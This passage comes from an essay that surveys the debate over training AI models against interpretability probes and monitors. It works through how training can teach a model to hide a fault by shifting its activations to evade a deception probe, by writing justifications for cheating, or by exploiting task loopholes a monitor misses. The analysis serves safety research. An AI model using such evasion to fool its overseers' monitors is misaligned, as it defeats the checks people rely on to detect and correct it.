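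Nanda answers that "internals" covers many different tools. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones might still work, and so might activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He adds that, apart from probes for detecting misuse, researchers haven't yet shown that reading internals does anything important for safety, so there may be little to lose. But this is a weak reason to train on such tools, because a tool too unreliable to audit a model probably misses many forms of the fault it is meant to detect, and that is when training on it is most dangerous.

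They also disagree about the burden of proof. Schoen expects companies to use any method that helps with capabilities or deployment unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and he thinks this puts the burden on the wrong side. Nanda says outside researchers could easily run the tests, and considers them a high priority.

### Removing the fault or hiding it

The second premise is that training rewards both outcomes, in an unspecified proportion. The blogger williawa argues in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) that this proportion varies enormously between methods.

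Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task, and a probe for cheating flags 16 of them. If the probe is accurate, nearly all of the other 16 are honest. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already occurs, so if the flagged attempts are penalised, it will at first mostly strengthen honesty. Now suppose the developer instead adds the probe's score to the loss and lets the gradient pass through the probe. Cheating may involve circuits all over the network, but the probe reads a single direction in the activations. Shifting the activations slightly so that the probe misses the cheating is much easier than rebuilding the circuits, so gradient descent will tend to shift the activations.

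The first half of this argument is sound for the start of training, but the proportion can change. If the probe misses one cheat in 20, about one of the 16 attempts that pass is a hidden cheat and the other 15 are honest. If hidden cheating earns more reward than honest work, and each update raises its odds relative to honest work by 5%, the two become equally common after about 56 updates. That would fit the OpenAI experiment, where the improvement came first and the evasion later. If honest work earns just as much reward, hidden cheating has no advantage, which may be why Wong and colleagues saw less cheating on easier problems.

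williawa ranks four set-ups from most to least likely to hide the fault. Passing the gradient through the probe comes first, followed by using the probe's score as a reward, using a reward from a probe on a frozen copy of the model, and keeping the model's beliefs separate from the part that learns from rewards. He concedes that his argument probably fails against a superintelligent model that is actively working out how to subvert the probe.

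A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post about the human brain, discussed below, is more optimistic than Nanda about regularly retraining a probe. The commenter proposes refitting the probe at every training step and including the fitting in the gradient calculation, so that the model gains nothing from small shifts in its activations. The commenter admits that the model could still switch to a more complicated encoding that the probe can't read, which is what worries Nanda.

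### Keeping rewards away from beliefs

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that training language models on interpretability tools in the straightforward way is "almost definitely a very bad idea". The exception would be if the tools became good enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without the same problem.

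People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to a belief, much as a probe responds to an activation. If rewards could change beliefs directly, people would learn to believe that their friends were always fine. Byrnes's explanation for why they don't is that the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. It improves beliefs by predicting sensory input, while rewards change only how much a person wants each imagined outcome.

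On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a deception probe feeds into the reward, and the system already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. If the system tries the second plan, the reward will reinforce that plan. A plan that only partly avoids the probe may also earn slightly more, which lets the system improve its evasion step by step. The separation still helps, because rewards can't directly create a hidden plan that the system's beliefs don't already contain. But neither the separation nor Goodfire's frozen copy prevents rewards from selecting among existing plans.

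It is also unclear how to build the separation into a language model, which uses the same weights for what it knows and what it tends to do. One commenter suggests gradient routing, which confines certain updates to chosen weights, but notes that separate weights for beliefs and desires may not exist and that creating them could make the model less capable.

### Discarding models instead of training them

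A company can also use an interpretability tool to choose which model to release, without using it to train any model. In *Validating a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott (2025) argues that this is a different kind of optimisation from training, not just a weaker one.

In his example, a developer has a list of training methods, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks a method at random, trains a model, tests it once at the end, and starts again with another method if it fails. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the test passed every aligned model, the chance would be 10 in 19,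 or 53%.

Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalise failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. He then expects the chance to drop back to about 10%, because training will mostly make that small change.

Thousands of updates can have this effect even if each one does very little. For the version of the test that passes every aligned model, if each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding a detectable fault and no chance of repairing it, about 95% of the 81 misaligned models that would have failed will pass after 3,000 updates. Including the 9 that passed anyway, 86 misaligned models and 10 aligned ones now pass, so a model that passes has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

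MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate "I want a million pounds", the first to succeed probably does speak French. But if you announce the question on a poster, the first person to see it can look up the answer without speaking French.

One way to measure the difference is to count the bits of information the test contributes. In the original example, 18% of models pass, so testing until one passes uses about $\log_2(1/0.18) \approx 2.5$ bits. Training on 32 pass-or-fail verdicts per update for 3,000 updates could use up to 96,000 bits. Mowshowitz has this kind of budget in mind when he calls the bits from an interpretability tool precious.

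### When discarding is not enough

MacDermott acknowledges that his example may be too optimistic. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Real developers also use earlier test results to decide what to try next, rather than choosing methods at random. This puts some optimisation pressure on the test, though usually far less than gradient descent does.

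Another problem, which readers pointed out, is that training methods may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard and no method works, and an even chance that 20% of methods work. On average, 10% of models are still aligned. A model that passes has a 69% chance of being aligned in the easier world and no chance in the harder one. A developer who keeps going until something passes will get a passing model in either world, so the overall chance that it is aligned is about 35% rather than 50%. A long run of failures therefore makes it less likely that the model that finally passes is aligned.

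*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, disputes the claim that training on a good test is always worse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

$$\text{odds(aligned after passing)} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \text{odds(aligned)}.$$

In MacDermott's example this is $9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1$, or even odds. Training on the test can reduce the first factor but also increase the second. In the worst case, every model passes and the first factor falls to 1. Training on the test would then still give better odds if it raised the number of aligned models from 10 in 100 to more than 50.

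The reply suggests this might happen because a model early in training may be too weak to fake a test, so satisfying it could require real changes, and values learned early may persist. Other tests could make matters worse. Penalising models for admitting mistakes, for instance, would punish honest models that make a few small mistakes but spare dishonest models that never admit any.

Discarding models that fail is also expensive. With an 18% pass rate, a developer needs an average of between five and six training runs to get one model that passes. At $10 billion per run, the reply's example of an expensive run, that comes to about $56 billion. A company that can afford only one run can't rely on discarding. The reply recommends using good tests on disposable runs to find out which training methods work, then dropping the ones that don't.

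### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire tries to get both benefits by proposing to train with interpretability tools that need little compute and test with more powerful ones. It suggests using sparse autoencoders and similar methods for training, then activation oracles and AI agents that can spend a long time investigating a model for the final test.

The proposal works only if the tools miss different forms of a fault. Suppose each of two tools misses 10% of the forms. Successful training against the first tool leaves only forms that it misses. If the second tool's misses are unrelated to the first's, it will still catch 90% of those. If it misses half of what the first tool misses, it will catch only 50%, even though its accuracy on ordinary models looks the same in both cases.

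Goodfire recognises this limit in its essay, writing that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information, and that a model might represent something in a way that none of them can express. It therefore prefers more flexible tools for testing. The held-out judges that lost accuracy in Wong and colleagues' study are a reason for caution.

Goodfire's other principle is to avoid opposing what the data teaches. Its long-term plan is to split each training update into meaningful components and choose which ones the model learns from. A language model with a written set of principles could eventually make that choice. Satya Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, asks whether choosing components differs from penalising bad thoughts. A commenter on Benson's post answers that it would differ only if people could correctly interpret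 every component, because otherwise training pressure moves into the components nobody understands.

That reply is right that the selection is only as good as the labels, but it assumes there is training pressure that can shift to other components. If the data rewards the unwanted behaviour, as text in pirate language rewards talking like a pirate, blocking one component leaves pressure on the others. If something else already accounts for the behaviour during training, as in preventative steering, there is less pressure on the model to learn it by another route. Each method has to be tested to see whether it removes the pressure or only redirects it, and Goodfire says only that training has not bypassed its methods so far.

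### Arguments for limited use

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively concludes that developers should train on some monitors, provided that those monitors are accurate and varied and that developers keep others out of training. Part of its evidence comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by the research organisation FAR. FAR trained models on coding tasks that contained a loophole and penalised them when a deception probe fired. Some models changed their activations so that the probe no longer fired, and others wrote justifications for the cheating. Training produced honest models when the probe penalty was large enough and was combined with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model.

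The post also argues that a penalty is a crude response to a detected fault. A developer could have a language model describe the fault at several levels of generality, derive a principle that also covers versions the monitor would miss, and train the faulty model on that principle. This might correct hidden forms of the fault along with visible ones, but the post doesn't cite a test of the full procedure. The post is also more favourable to training away sloppy work and cheating on tasks than to training away scheming, meaning deliberate deception in pursuit of hidden goals. A company that catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it at all.

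A commenter on williawa's post describes a more cautious approach, in which developers would use an interpretability tool only to watch for cheating. If its readings rose, they would stop training, find and fix the tasks the model had learned to exploit, and restart from a version saved before the cheating began. The tool never supplies a reward, so the model gets no direct incentive to evade it.

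Even without training on a monitor's verdicts, developers apply some indirect pressure when they fix the problems it finds. OpenAI warned in its paper that fixing only the loopholes a monitor finds may push the model towards the ones it can't find, although the company had no evidence of this happening. Mowshowitz would count any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model as pressure on the monitor. He quotes a parable by a researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that gradients can't enter and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. Toad is right, but fixing ten tasks after reading a monitor's reports applies far less pressure than training on its verdict for every answer.

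People who accept some training on interpretability tools still disagree about when to do it. A commenter on williawa's post suggests keeping a tool for testing until it stops being informative, and only then training on it. williawa would rather train on it early, while the model is less capable of evasion and its values are still forming. That would make the tool less useful for testing sooner, so it makes sense only if developers have another one for the final test.

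### What applies to attributions from queries

Mowshowitz's rule is ambiguous for feature attributions that can be computed from queries alone. An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, so training a model towards a certain score means training it to give certain outputs. When Michiels and colleagues' method corrects the spam filter's explanation, it adds an altered email with a new label. The rule seems to forbid this if it counts as training on an explanation, but allow it if it counts as training on outputs. Which description is used matters less than whether anyone was relying on the same scores to check the model.

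A model can't satisfy such a score by shifting its activations alone, which williawa considers the easiest way to fool a probe. But it can still change its outputs on rare inputs, as the spam filter did when its score for word $a$ went to zero. The first three premises therefore hold for attributions too.

The fourth depends on what other access people have. Attributions computed from queries come at the output end of Schoen's causal order, so a developer who trains on them can still inspect the reasoning and the activations. Someone with only query access can inspect neither, so they need to keep some queries in reserve, ideally ones that test the behaviour directly on new inputs. A second attribution method may not be enough, since the same model can produce misleading attributions under both SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

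Byrnes's question about what the training signal can change matters most when a method uses attributions to divide up a reward, as SCAR does. Training doesn't change the reward model, so the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes but can't distort the explanation by altering the model being explained.

Customers who can't retrain a model are usually closer to MacDermott's case of testing and discarding. Choosing the best of ten prompts by an attribution score uses at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information from the score. An automated search is closer to training, because it scores thousands of prompts and builds each new batch from the previous winners. Biddulph and Carroll's experiment selected only for task reward. If a search also selects for a good explanation score, the customer needs a different test to find out whether the winning prompt is better.
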